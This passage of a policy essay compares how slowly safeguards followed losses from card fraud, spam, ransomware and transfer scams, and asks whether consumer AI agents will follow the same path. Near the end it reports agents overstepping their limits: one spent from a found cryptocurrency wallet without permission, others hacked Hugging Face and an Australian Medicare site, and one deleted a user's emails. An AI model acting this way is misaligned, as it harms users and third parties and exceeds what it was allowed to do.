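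These rules don't make the agent's developer pay in any of the four cases, although only the developer can make the agent better at reading listings. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A shopper could try to sue the developer now, but people at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many would. A $400 claim costs too much to pursue alone, and most online services' terms require arbitration and bar class actions.

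Consumer groups also want stronger rights against banks. The National Consumer Law Center, which took part in the symposium, has long argued that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act should protect people who are tricked into sending money. Extending that protection to agents would help a shopper whose agent was tricked into paying a fake shop, and banks would bear more of the losses that their new terms assign to customers. It would not help with the misread listing, because that case involved no deception.

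## What the cases share and where they differ

An effective safeguard against online card fraud came about two years after the first widespread losses. One against ransomware took about eleven years, and the United States still has no effective safeguard against transfer scams.

| Case | First public warning | Mass use | First widespread losses | First effective safeguard | Safeguard lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
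| Online card fraud | 1997 | About 1998 | 2000 | 2002 | About 2 years |
| Email spam | 1975 | About 1997 | 1999 | 2004 | About 5 years |
| Ransomware | 1996 | About 2000 | 2013 | 2024 (provisional) | About 11 years |
| Transfer scams, UK | 2016 | About 2010 | 2017 | 2024 (provisional) | About 7 years |
| Transfer scams, US | 2018 | 2018 | 2021 | None yet | 5 years so far |
| Personal agents | 2022 | 2026 | Not established | Not established | Unknown |

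These lags depend heavily on what counts as a safeguard. If the table counted Europe's identity checks instead of shops' order screening, card fraud would have the longest completed lag, at 20 years, instead of the shortest. Comparing the lags of two safeguards against the same crime is therefore more informative than comparing lags across crimes.

The next table sets four possible explanations for a long lag against the cases.

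| Explanation | Card fraud | Spam | Ransomware | Transfer scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever could fix the problem did not bear the loss | Fits identity checks, not order screening | Fits sender authentication, not filtering | Fits only in part | Fits |
| Losses were small and scattered | Does not fit | Fits, but filters came fairly soon | Fits the early years | Scattered but not small |
| The safeguard needed many adopters at once | Fits identity checks, not order screening | Fits sender authentication, not filtering | Does not fit backups | Fits name checks |
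| Attackers adapted | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

### Who could fix the problem and who paid for it

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. He expected problems wherever the party who could protect a system didn't suffer when it failed. His main example was again cash machines. He added that American banks had much less fraud than European banks while spending less on security, though the survey he cited gave no fraud rates.

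The later cases provide better evidence. Shops paid for card fraud and were screening orders within about two years. Card issuers, which didn't pay for it, were much slower to check who the buyer was. British banks did more to stop transfer scams once they had to refund the victims, while American banks seldom have to give refunds.

Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might happily spend $100 on software to protect the computer, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon. The owners of computers in spam botnets likewise had little reason to pay to stop the spam, since it went to other people. Varian proposed charging the network operators whose customers' machines sent the attack traffic, so that the operators would press those customers to install protection.

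Ransomware fits the explanation badly, because a firm without backups loses its own files. Its clients lose too, but almost every loss also affects someone else. If the explanation is broadened to cover ransomware, it is hard to think of a case it would exclude.

For personal agents, nobody has settled who will bear the losses. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

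### Small and scattered losses

The lag for spam was only about five years, although this explanation predicts a very long one because spam wasted only a few seconds of each recipient's time at once. The lag was short because a large mail provider received complaints from millions of users and could see how much they added up to.

Transfer scams were much more serious for each victim. British victims lost an average of about £5,400 per case in 2017, and the Zelle scams that four American banks disclosed averaged about $1,100. These are large sums for a household, yet nobody published a count of the British losses before 2017. The important factor seems to be whether one organisation sees the total and has a reason to care about it. A shop sees all its chargebacks in its own accounts every month, but a fraud victim knows only about their own loss.

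Scattered losses explain the slow response to ransomware only until 2021, when the Colonial Pipeline attack made it a national priority. Effective action still took about three more years.

### Safeguards that need many adopters

SET was useless to a shopper unless shops and banks used it too. Email authentication had the same problem, and 21 years passed between the first proposal and the rules Gmail and Yahoo imposed on bulk senders. A British name check works only if the receiving bank answers the query.

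Backups are the clearest counterexample. A firm can make them on its own, yet ransomware had the longest lag in the first table.

*A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) describes a related problem, free riding. If a security patch slows down every computer that installs it, each owner might prefer to skip it and hope that enough others install it to keep attacks from spreading. Free riding probably explains little about WannaCry, because hospitals that skipped the patch were themselves exposed. It fits ransom payments better, since each one helps fund attacks on others.

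Card fraud and spam can't show whether liability or the need for many adopters mattered more. In both cases, the safeguards that came late needed many adopters and depended on people who didn't bear most of the loss. The British refund rule doesn't separate the two factors either, because it made banks liable and applied to all of them on the same day.

### Attackers who adapt

Spammers moved to botnets, ransomware gangs began stealing data, and some scammers turned to international transfers, which the British refund rule doesn't cover. Card thieves learned to trick people into revealing their one-time codes.

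Anderson gives a reason to expect attackers to keep finding a way in. Imagine a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours a year will find about one flaw. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. (Anderson's own figures, 100,000 flaws and 10%, would require ten times as much testing.)

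The calculation is too pessimistic about fraud, because a defender can make a crime less profitable without finding every flaw. Spam filters let some messages through but still kept inboxes usable. Since attackers adapted in all four cases, adaptation can't explain why some lags were several times longer than others. It better explains why crime often returns after a safeguard has worked.

### Warnings that came early or missed the target

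Each type of crime had a public warning before its first recorded widespread losses. The warnings came from one year ahead for British transfer scams to 24 years ahead for spam, and earlier warnings did not bring a shorter lag. Some came too early to be much use. Hardly anyone had email in 1975, when the spam warning was published.

Even people who acted on a warning could prepare for the wrong threat. Netscape built SSL to stop eavesdroppers, but thieves targeted shops' databases instead. The SET protocol addressed that theft, but hardly anyone used it.

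Warnings are also easy to find after the event. *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild* (Felt, Finifter and colleagues, 2011) discussed seven possible motives for future malicious software on phones, including fake clicks on advertisements, government spying and theft through contactless payments. Whichever of these later became common, a historian could date the warning to 2011. A table like the one above leaves out warnings of harms that never happened, so it can't show how often a warning deserves action.

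### The missing success stories

Card fraud, spam, ransomware and transfer scams are well known because they did a lot of harm, so choosing them as examples almost guarantees the finding that safeguards come late.

Suppose ten new technologies each attracted a credible warning, and six of them got safeguards before anyone lost much. Journalists and researchers would write mostly about the other four. Someone who read only those histories would wrongly conclude that warnings never work. Nobody knows the real proportion, because there is no list of harms that were prevented.

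### Smartphones and the lessons of the PC

Smartphone apps are a case where companies built in strong protection before most people used the technology.

On a personal computer of the 1990s or early 2000s, a program could usually do anything its user could. Someone who installed a free game gave it access to tax records, letters and saved passwords. Anderson thought competition explained this, because strict security would have made programs harder to write and Microsoft needed developers to write for Windows.

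Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 without support for other companies' apps, though programmers soon found ways to install them. In an October letter, Steve Jobs promised developers official tools by February 2008. He said the wait was due to the difficulty of opening the phone while protecting users from "viruses, malware, privacy attacks, etc." (Elmer-DeWitt, 2007, *Steve Jobs*).

Jobs cited viruses that had already spread from phone to phone, and praised Nokia for restricting some new models to apps signed by a known developer. Apple was therefore learning partly from small outbreaks on other companies' phones. Jobs did not mention personal computers, but the protections that Apple and Google introduced in 2008 also reversed how most PCs worked.

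Both companies isolated apps from each other. *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (2017) explains that Android treats each app as a separate user of the phone, so a game can't open a banking app's files, just as one employee can't open another's private folder on an office computer. An attacker who takes over one app needs a second flaw to reach the rest of the phone, according to Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction*.

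An app must ask for permission to use anything outside its own area, such as the contacts or the camera. Early versions of Android showed a list of permissions when the user installed an app, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. The list was not much help in spotting malicious apps. Felt and colleagues found that malicious apps asked for more permissions on average, but many honest apps also asked for a lot. The clearest difference was in permission to send text messages, which 73% of the malicious apps requested, compared with only 4% of the others. Since Android 6.0, apps have been able to ask for each permission when they need it.

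The companies differed most over their stores. Apple reviewed every app and did not allow apps from anywhere else. Google let people install apps from any source and, in 2011, did not review apps before listing them in its own store.

### How well the protections worked

Felt and colleagues found 46 malicious programs that spread on phones between January 2009 and June 2011: 24 attacked Symbian (the system on most Nokia smartphones), 18 attacked Android and four attacked iPhones. All four iPhone programs worked only on phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, and none came from Apple's store. Symbian also had a review process, but at least 29% of its malicious programs got past it.

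Apple's reviewers may not deserve the credit. About half of the 46 programs made money by sending texts to premium-rate numbers, and iPhones required users to confirm every text an app wanted to send. Felt and colleagues suggest that criminals may have avoided iPhones for this reason. If so, a safeguard Apple had built in beforehand still worked, though it was much simpler than store review.

Studies of phone networks disagree about how many devices were infected. *The Core of the Matter*, by Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues, looked for contact with servers linked to known phone malware in three weeks of data from an American network in 2012. It found such contact from 3,492 of 380 million devices, or about 0.0009%. The study could not track devices across days, so the 380 million counts most devices many times.

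In *Uncovering the Footprints of Malicious Traffic in Cellular Data Networks*, Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah used a wider range of security alerts from one week in 2013 and got 0.17%, almost 200 times as high. The rate was 0.39% for Android and 0.22% for Apple's devices, and they concluded that Apple's closed approach was failing to stop malware. But many of the alerts were for apps that leaked a phone's location or serial number, which is less serious than stealing a password. Android isolates apps too, so comparing it with the iPhone can't show how either would have done without isolation.

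Personal computers offer a rough comparison. The Register's *Win XP?* (2013) gives Microsoft's infection rate for the old Windows XP as 9.1 per 1,000 machines. That is about five times the rate of 1.7 per 1,000 that Raghuramu and colleagues give for phones. According to Microsoft's *New cybersecurity report details risk of running unsupported software* (2013), XP was infected six times as often as Windows 8, which implies a rate of about 1.5 per 1,000 for Windows 8, close to the rate for phones. Phones were therefore probably safer than PCs running XP, but not clearly safer than those running Windows 8.

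The Windows figures also support the idea that design matters, because users of both versions encountered malware at roughly similar rates, but XP's users may have been less careful in other ways. Infection rates can also change quickly. BetaNews' *Windows 7 shows higher infection rates than XP* (2014) reports that Microsoft's overall rate for PCs tripled to 17.8 per 1,000 in late 2013, mostly because of one program disguised as a security tool.

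Phones still picked up unwanted apps as they became more valuable to criminals. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) examined records from 12 million Android devices over four months of 2019 and found that between 10% and 24% encountered at least one unwanted app, a category that includes aggressive advertising as well as malware. That is widespread harm by the standard used for the other cases, so smartphones are an example of limiting harm early rather than preventing it altogether.

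Google's store supplied 87% of installations in that study but only 67% of the unwanted ones. Apps from elsewhere were therefore about three times as likely to be unwanted. This suggests a central store helps, even though most unwanted apps came through it.

### What the protections cost

Apple controls its store, so it can decide what software iPhone owners use. Early on, developers complained of rejections that seemed arbitrary and came with little explanation. Apple also takes a commission on many sales, which gives it a commercial reason to keep other stores out even if they are safe.

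Android was meant to be different in that developers did not need central approval. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by Google employees, lists open access among the system's five basic rules.

Google has now narrowed that rule. Since 30 September 2026, app developers have had to verify their identities in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Simons (2026) reports in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the rest of the world will follow in January 2027. People can still install apps from unverified developers, but only after several extra steps and a 24-hour wait. The wait could help someone if a caller is pressing them to install an app immediately.

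Google's *Android developer verification* justifies the change by saying that the company found over 90 times more malware from outside its store than inside it. The difference in the 2019 data was only threefold, perhaps because Google counted only malware. Google's figure therefore supports the change more strongly than independent evidence does.

The campaign Keep Android Open objects that developers will have to pay Google a fee and show government identification before they can share an app, even with friends. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) confirms that owners can still install unregistered apps, so the campaign goes too far when it says the change takes away their right to run whatever software they choose. Its objection to registration is stronger, because a developer who fears a government may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

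### Why smartphones got protection early

Apple made the phone, its operating system and its only official store, so it could introduce all three protections without waiting for other companies. It had no established library of outside apps that stricter rules would break. The closed store also became a source of income, which made this safeguard unusually attractive to Apple.

Google entered the market later and needed to attract developers, and its store had looser rules. This fits Anderson's account of why software companies neglect security, but Google may simply have valued openness more.

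Any of these differences could explain why smartphones did better than email or online card payments. Four cases of serious harm and one of relative success are too few to tell which, since there are about as many possible explanations as cases. Smartphones show that a company can build in useful protection before most of its customers arrive. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often that happens, especially one included here because it turned out fairly well.

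A better test would take every consumer technology that reached, say, 50 million users, including those nobody associates with crime, and record the warnings, safeguards and losses for each.

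## Whether personal agents will follow the same path, and what would show it

Personal agents will probably get some safeguards early and others late. Meta can change Muse for every user at once, and it responded to most of the known problems before they caused large losses. But banks, shops and developers have to agree on who pays when an agent gets a purchase wrong, or a government has to impose a rule. Such agreements and rules have usually come only after heavy losses.

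### Learning from harm or preventing it

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies usually become safer by taking risks, making mistakes and recovering from them. He called this resilience and contrasted it with anticipation, but he accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

*Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, says anticipation requires knowing what harm to expect, how likely it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. The article says this is often impossible. Resilience relies instead on general resources such as money, knowledge and capable organisations, which help with problems nobody predicted.

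Agent developers have some of the knowledge they need to add safeguards before consumers are harmed. They have known about prompt injection since 2022 and have partial remedies, but they can't estimate how often criminals will try it. A spending cap limits losses without anyone having to predict their cause. If an agent can spend only $200 a week, the cap limits the loss from a misread price, a planted instruction or a stolen password.

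The Wildavskys also complain that supporters of precaution count the harm a restriction prevents and ignore the harm it causes. The banks' ban on agents moving money, for example, deprives customers of the extra interest an agent could have earned them.

Trial and error works less well when the people harmed by an error are not the ones who have to learn from it. If an agent books the wrong hotel, its developer may never find out, or may find out but have little reason to act.

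The British scholar David Collingridge described a different problem in 1980. Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology comes to have people with an interest in keeping it, and they obstruct control. Mailing lists were a small obstacle of this kind to sender authentication, because they depended on the old way of sending email.

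In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling point out that most people who cite the dilemma neglect Collingridge's remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. Genus and Stirling add that experience with similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes before they know much about a new technology. Agent developers in 2026 could draw on experience with card fraud and transfer scams, so they knew far more than email's designers did in 1975.

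Central updates also make agents easier to change than most of the technologies Collingridge had in mind. But developers can't use an update to change a bank's contracts or make a shop accept a new kind of refund. Those contracts and refund policies could become harder to change as more businesses come to depend on agents.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument about AI much like Wildavsky's. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They think regulators can seldom identify its risks before people use it, so they favour resilience.

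Narayanan and Kapoor's version of resilience still includes a lot of preparation. They want early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers in place before a disaster, to limit the damage.

They expect markets to provide much of the safety, with regulation filling the gaps. Companies neglect safety when others bear the harm, and they stop neglecting it when regulation makes them pay for that harm. Their example of success is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo overtook Cruise, which lost its licence after a serious accident. They contrast this with social media, where it is hard to show that a product caused a particular harm.

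A personal agent can cause both kinds of harm. A non-refundable booking on the wrong date is easy to trace, but other losses go unreported because the customer doesn't notice them. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price. A shopper who pays $15 extra because a seller worked out how much she was willing to pay will probably never know.

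The history of self-driving cars is also less encouraging than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, kept moving with the barrier attached, and scraped five parked vehicles, according to *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026). The federal incident database shows robotaxis still driving on after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. These cases show that companies can repeat each other's mistakes even when a regulator collects the reports, though they don't show that robotaxis are becoming more dangerous overall.

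Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that AI systems will have to work reliably on minor tasks before people trust them with important ones. Summer Yue tested OpenClaw this way. It worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, then deleted emails from her real one.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that very fast adoption could leave regulators too little time, and they wrote in 2025 that they had not yet seen adoption that fast in consequential tasks. Muse passed 10 million downloads about ten weeks after its launch. Many of those users may never let it spend money, but this is the kind of speed Narayanan and Kapoor said to watch for.

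### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital may spend years choosing an AI system while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own. The banks' experience with agents supports this. JPMorgan and others banned outside agents, but customers handed over their passwords anyway.

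The AI Futures Project also says people should act on their best estimate of a risk, and not behave as though everything is safe because they are unsure. In early March 2020, for example, some people dismissed the coronavirus because predictions of a pandemic rested on unproven assumptions. The group's main concern is AI far more capable than people. Its argument is weaker for shopping agents, because a bank can refund a bad purchase.

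Thompson, a journalist, also asks whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say Thompson would justify extraordinary government action by pointing to dangers that even developers don't foresee. In their view, a measure needs a stronger justification the more of these three things it does: restrict people because of harm that has not happened, burden companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking.

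A law requiring agents to ask before giving out a home address would have only the first feature. It would apply to the company whose product reveals the address, and a legislature could pass it in the usual way. So someone could accept most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against emergency powers and still support early consumer protection rules for agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that government action could plausibly have reduced the damage from early computer worms, and that the US government has invested little in resilience. Both sides of the debate support transparency and auditing, yet Narayanan and Kapoor had still seen no concrete federal action on either. This lack of action is a problem for their side too, because Wildavsky's approach depends on capable institutions to learn from mistakes.

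### Whether small accidents lead to action

Elmore (2025) argues in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that a small accident usually leaves people confused, blaming the wrong cause or used to the harm, although those who hope to learn from accidents often assume it will alert everyone. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an accident prompts action only if people already understand what it would mean, recognise it quickly and know what to do next.

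Elmore is concerned with much larger disasters, but Muse's keyboard sale followed a similar pattern. Robb thought Muse had overstepped, while Meta found no breach of its privacy controls. A reader could reasonably conclude that the agent was dangerous, that the permission screen was confusing, or that Robb had been careless, and each conclusion calls for a different response.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies usually respond to strange behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. This limits what they learn from errors inside the model. The limitation matters less for permissions, spending limits and shared links, which are ordinary software that engineers can inspect.

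*Warning Shots* (2026) argues that governments may act without waiting for a disaster, because advanced AI could kill politicians along with everyone else. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before the first explosion. A reader replied that most people change their minds about such risks only after something visceral happens. Whoever is right, the argument doesn't apply to consumer losses, because they don't threaten politicians' lives.

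### What could make the lag shorter or longer

A few large companies run the most widely used agents, and each can fix its product without asking customers to install anything. By contrast, companies and hospitals hit by WannaCry had to install Microsoft's patch themselves, and many didn't. But a fault in a popular agent also reaches millions of people the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor compare dependence on one AI model to the dependence on Windows that let worms spread widely in the 2000s.

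A hypothetical fault shows how these effects combine. It costs one user in 10,000 some money each week. One victim in ten complains, the company investigates after 50 complaints, and the repair takes two weeks.

| | Agent with 100,000 users | Agent with 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Victims each week | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time until 50 complaints | 50 weeks | Half a week |
| Victims by then | 500 | 500 |
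| Further victims during the repair | 20 | 2,000 |

The company with more users notices the fault about 100 times sooner, but nearly five times as many people lose money. So many people can be harmed even when the safeguard lag is short. For a very popular agent, being able to switch off a faulty feature within an hour would help more than collecting complaints faster.

If only one victim in 100 complained, the larger company would need five weeks to notice, and by then 5,000 people would have lost money. Such low reporting is realistic. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) reports that Americans aged 60 and over told the Federal Trade Commission about $3 billion of fraud losses in 2025. The commission estimates the true total at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion, so the reports covered at most 22% of the money and perhaps less than 3%.

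Logs could make up for some of this. An agent's developer can record the user's request, the pages the agent read and the actions it took, while an online shop in 2000 knew little more than a card number and an address. The developer could search its logs for other victims after a single complaint. Outsiders can't search the logs unless the developer cooperates or a court orders it to. Meta, for example, has not published the records that might show whether Muse's bank balances were real.

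Disputes over blame will probably cause the longest delays. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user, developer, shop and bank can each blame another. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (2026) describes consumer protection liability as extending to what autonomous agents do, which gives the FTC a way to act against developers. But a regulator's case can take years and may not get a particular shopper's money back.

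Safeguards that a developer can install alone may lag by about two years, as order screening by online shops did. Safeguards that depend on sharing losses could take five years or more, as refunds for British transfer scams did. These are rough guesses from very few earlier cases.

### Companion chatbots as a recent precedent

Companion chatbots hold long personal conversations, often as a friend, partner or fictional character. They are the closest AI precedent for personal agents, because a few companies run them and keep the conversations, and millions of people adopted them quickly.

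| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Italy's data protection regulator orders the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people |
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports that a man died by suicide after weeks of talking to a chatbot on the app Chai |
| November 2023 and February 2024 | Two American users of Character.AI, aged 13 and 14, die by suicide |
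| October 2024 | The mother of the 14-year-old, Sewell Setzer, sues Character.AI, which announces new protections for minors |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots |
| November 2025 | New York's law takes effect, and Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats |
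| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Eight more state attorneys general sue OpenAI, and Character.AI announces its bankruptcy |

These protections mostly came in response to harm. Italy's regulator acted before any widely reported death, but the main American protections for teenagers came after deaths and lawsuits. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors two years after the first of the two American deaths and 13 months after the first lawsuit, which was still faster than the responses to ransomware and transfer scams.

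It is harder to say whether the protections worked, because nobody publishes a regular count of deaths or serious harm linked to chatbots, and a conversation before a suicide does not prove that the chatbot caused it. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the attorneys general allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. By the test applied to the other technologies, no safeguard for companion chatbots has yet been shown to work.

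Logs helped families a great deal by letting them read what the chatbot had written and quote it in court. Logs also let companies measure things that nobody else can. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot harmed.

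Character.AI's bankruptcy shows a weakness in relying on liability. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion, Futurism reported, but the winning bid for its platform in December was just over $32 million. People with claims against a bankrupt company must share what is left with its other creditors. Meta could pay large damages, but a small developer of a popular agent might not be able to.

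The sale also transfers adult users' data to the buyer. If an agent's developer failed, a buyer might get access to customers' email and shopping histories as well as their conversations.

Harm from agents may not prompt such a fast response. The death of a child is easier to understand than thousands of small losses, and lawmakers find it harder to ignore. But a company can pay back lost money, and investigators can measure it more easily than they can show why someone died.

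### Seven signs to watch

Each sign in the table uses information that someone outside the companies can check.

| Sign and data source | Reactive path | Anticipatory path | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent losses in fraud reports by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the FBI | A separate count begins after large losses | A count begins while losses are small, and they stay small | No separate count in the headline figures |
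| Refund terms published by banks and card companies | Refunds follow complaints or lawsuits | Refunds exist before widespread losses | Leans reactive |
| Insurers' standard policy wording | Insurers demand safeguards after paying many claims | Insurers offer cover early to firms with good safeguards | Exclusions, with little sign of conditions |
| Default permissions on a newly installed agent | Companies narrow them after scandals | They start narrow | Mixed |
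| Near misses published by developers | The public hears through leaks and journalists | Developers publish them promptly | Mixed |
| First discovery of each serious attack, from security reports | Criminals find it first | Researchers find it first | Leans anticipatory for Muse |
| Laws and regulations on consumer agents | They follow a scandal | They take effect before one | Leans reactive |

Official figures might not show losses from personal agents even as those losses grow. Winters divides American scam losses into impersonation, investment, tech support and romance scams, among others, and a payment by a hijacked agent could fall into any of these categories or none. Visa sorts disputed payments into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes, but a purchase in which an agent misread an honest listing doesn't fit any of them well.

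Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026) reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Citi, PNC and Wells Fargo had moved in the opposite direction. American Express is acting in anticipation of such mistakes, and its offer gives it a reason to find out how often agents make them. Competitors could also learn what such protection costs.

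Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies since January 2026. The exclusions let insurers avoid paying for losses they foresee, but don't prevent those losses. A better sign that safeguards will come before harm would be an insurer offering agent developers cheaper cover for keeping spending caps and complete logs. Cyber-insurers began asking for offline backups only after paying many ransomware claims.

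**Default permissions.** Muse's approval screen for purchases is a narrow default. Its access to Android notifications may be a broad default, though Meta disputes this. Anyone could check an agent's defaults by installing it on a new phone, accepting only what the setup requires, and recording what the agent can read.

**Published near misses.** Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that Europe's reporting duty has important limits. It discusses OpenAI's incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Users, journalists and outside researchers brought Muse's main problems to the public's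 attention.

One sign is **whether researchers or criminals find a weakness first**. Claroc's researchers found Muse's exposed chats, and nobody has shown that criminals found them earlier. Criminals were first with OpenClaw's malicious add-ons. Researchers can miss attacks that criminals keep quiet, so the record probably looks better than it is.

Sixteen months before Muse, Winters (2025) warned in *Scamplified* that agents would get people used to sharing their screens and handing over control, which could make tech support scams easier. American shoppers still depend on payment laws older than these agents, and Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls their protection murky. Montana began investigating Muse only after news reports about its behaviour.

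The banks' bans are also precautionary, but they are a poor sign to track. A bank could lift its ban because agents had become safer or because customers were leaving, and its announcement might not make clear which.

### Three questions for the end of 2027

The answers to these questions should be public by 31 December 2027. The odds are rough judgements.

1. **Will the FTC or the FBI have published a dollar figure for losses caused by consumers' own AI agents?** The figure must cover payments that an agent made by mistake or because someone deceived or hijacked it. Scammers' use of AI to write messages or imitate voices doesn't count. The chance is about one in four, because the agencies would have to change how they sort complaints. If the first figure were $50 million and people reported agent losses as rarely as older Americans report fraud, the true loss would be between about $225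 million and $2 billion.

2. **Will Citi, PNC or Wells Fargo promise in its public terms to refund consumers when an outside agent exceeds its instructions?** A refund the law already requires doesn't count, and neither does an occasional goodwill payment. The chance is about one in ten. The banks have only just written terms that say the opposite, but pressure from Congress could change their minds, as it did with some Zelle scams.

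3. **Which will come first, a binding rule on who pays for consumer agents' mistakes or a single fault or attack that costs at least 1,000 people money?** The rule must be in force in Britain or at least one American state, and must specifically cover AI agents. A regulator, a court or the company must confirm the number of victims. The incident has perhaps a 45% chance of coming first and the rule 15%, which leaves a 40% chance of neither.

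If the rule comes first, that would be good evidence of anticipatory learning, even if the rule later needs changes. If the incident comes first, the time from the incident to the first refund rule will show how quickly governments react. The outcome would be hardest to interpret if neither happened, especially if the FTC and FBI still had no count of losses involving agents.

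## Measures that could bring safeguards sooner

Incident reporting, liability, safer default settings, testing before sale, and insurance could all bring safeguards sooner. All five existed for agents in some form by December 2026. But no AI reporting law clearly covers an agent spending a few hundred dollars by mistake, which seems to be the loss a consumer is most likely to suffer.

### What aviation learns from near misses

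In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely fly. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such mistakes from pilots, controllers and mechanics, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are not protected. NASA runs the scheme because pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The scheme has received about two million reports.

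Flying has become far safer since then, but not only because of reporting. After the 1974 crash the FAA also made airlines install a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. The main evidence that reporting helps comes from particular hazards that airlines heard about in time.

Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage. The OECD's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), for example, starts from a news article, which an AI system then summarises and classifies. Such a database would include Muse's keyboard sale, which made the news, but miss mistakes that nobody publicised.

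### What OpenAI reported, and when

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI created one in 2026, after its agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and published the first six reports under it that September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

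By mid-October there were 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or publish them, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In the case closest to a consumer loss, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test on 26 June and spent money from it without permission. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was allowed, but ended with the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

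The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models hacked into the site while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
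|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the site, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

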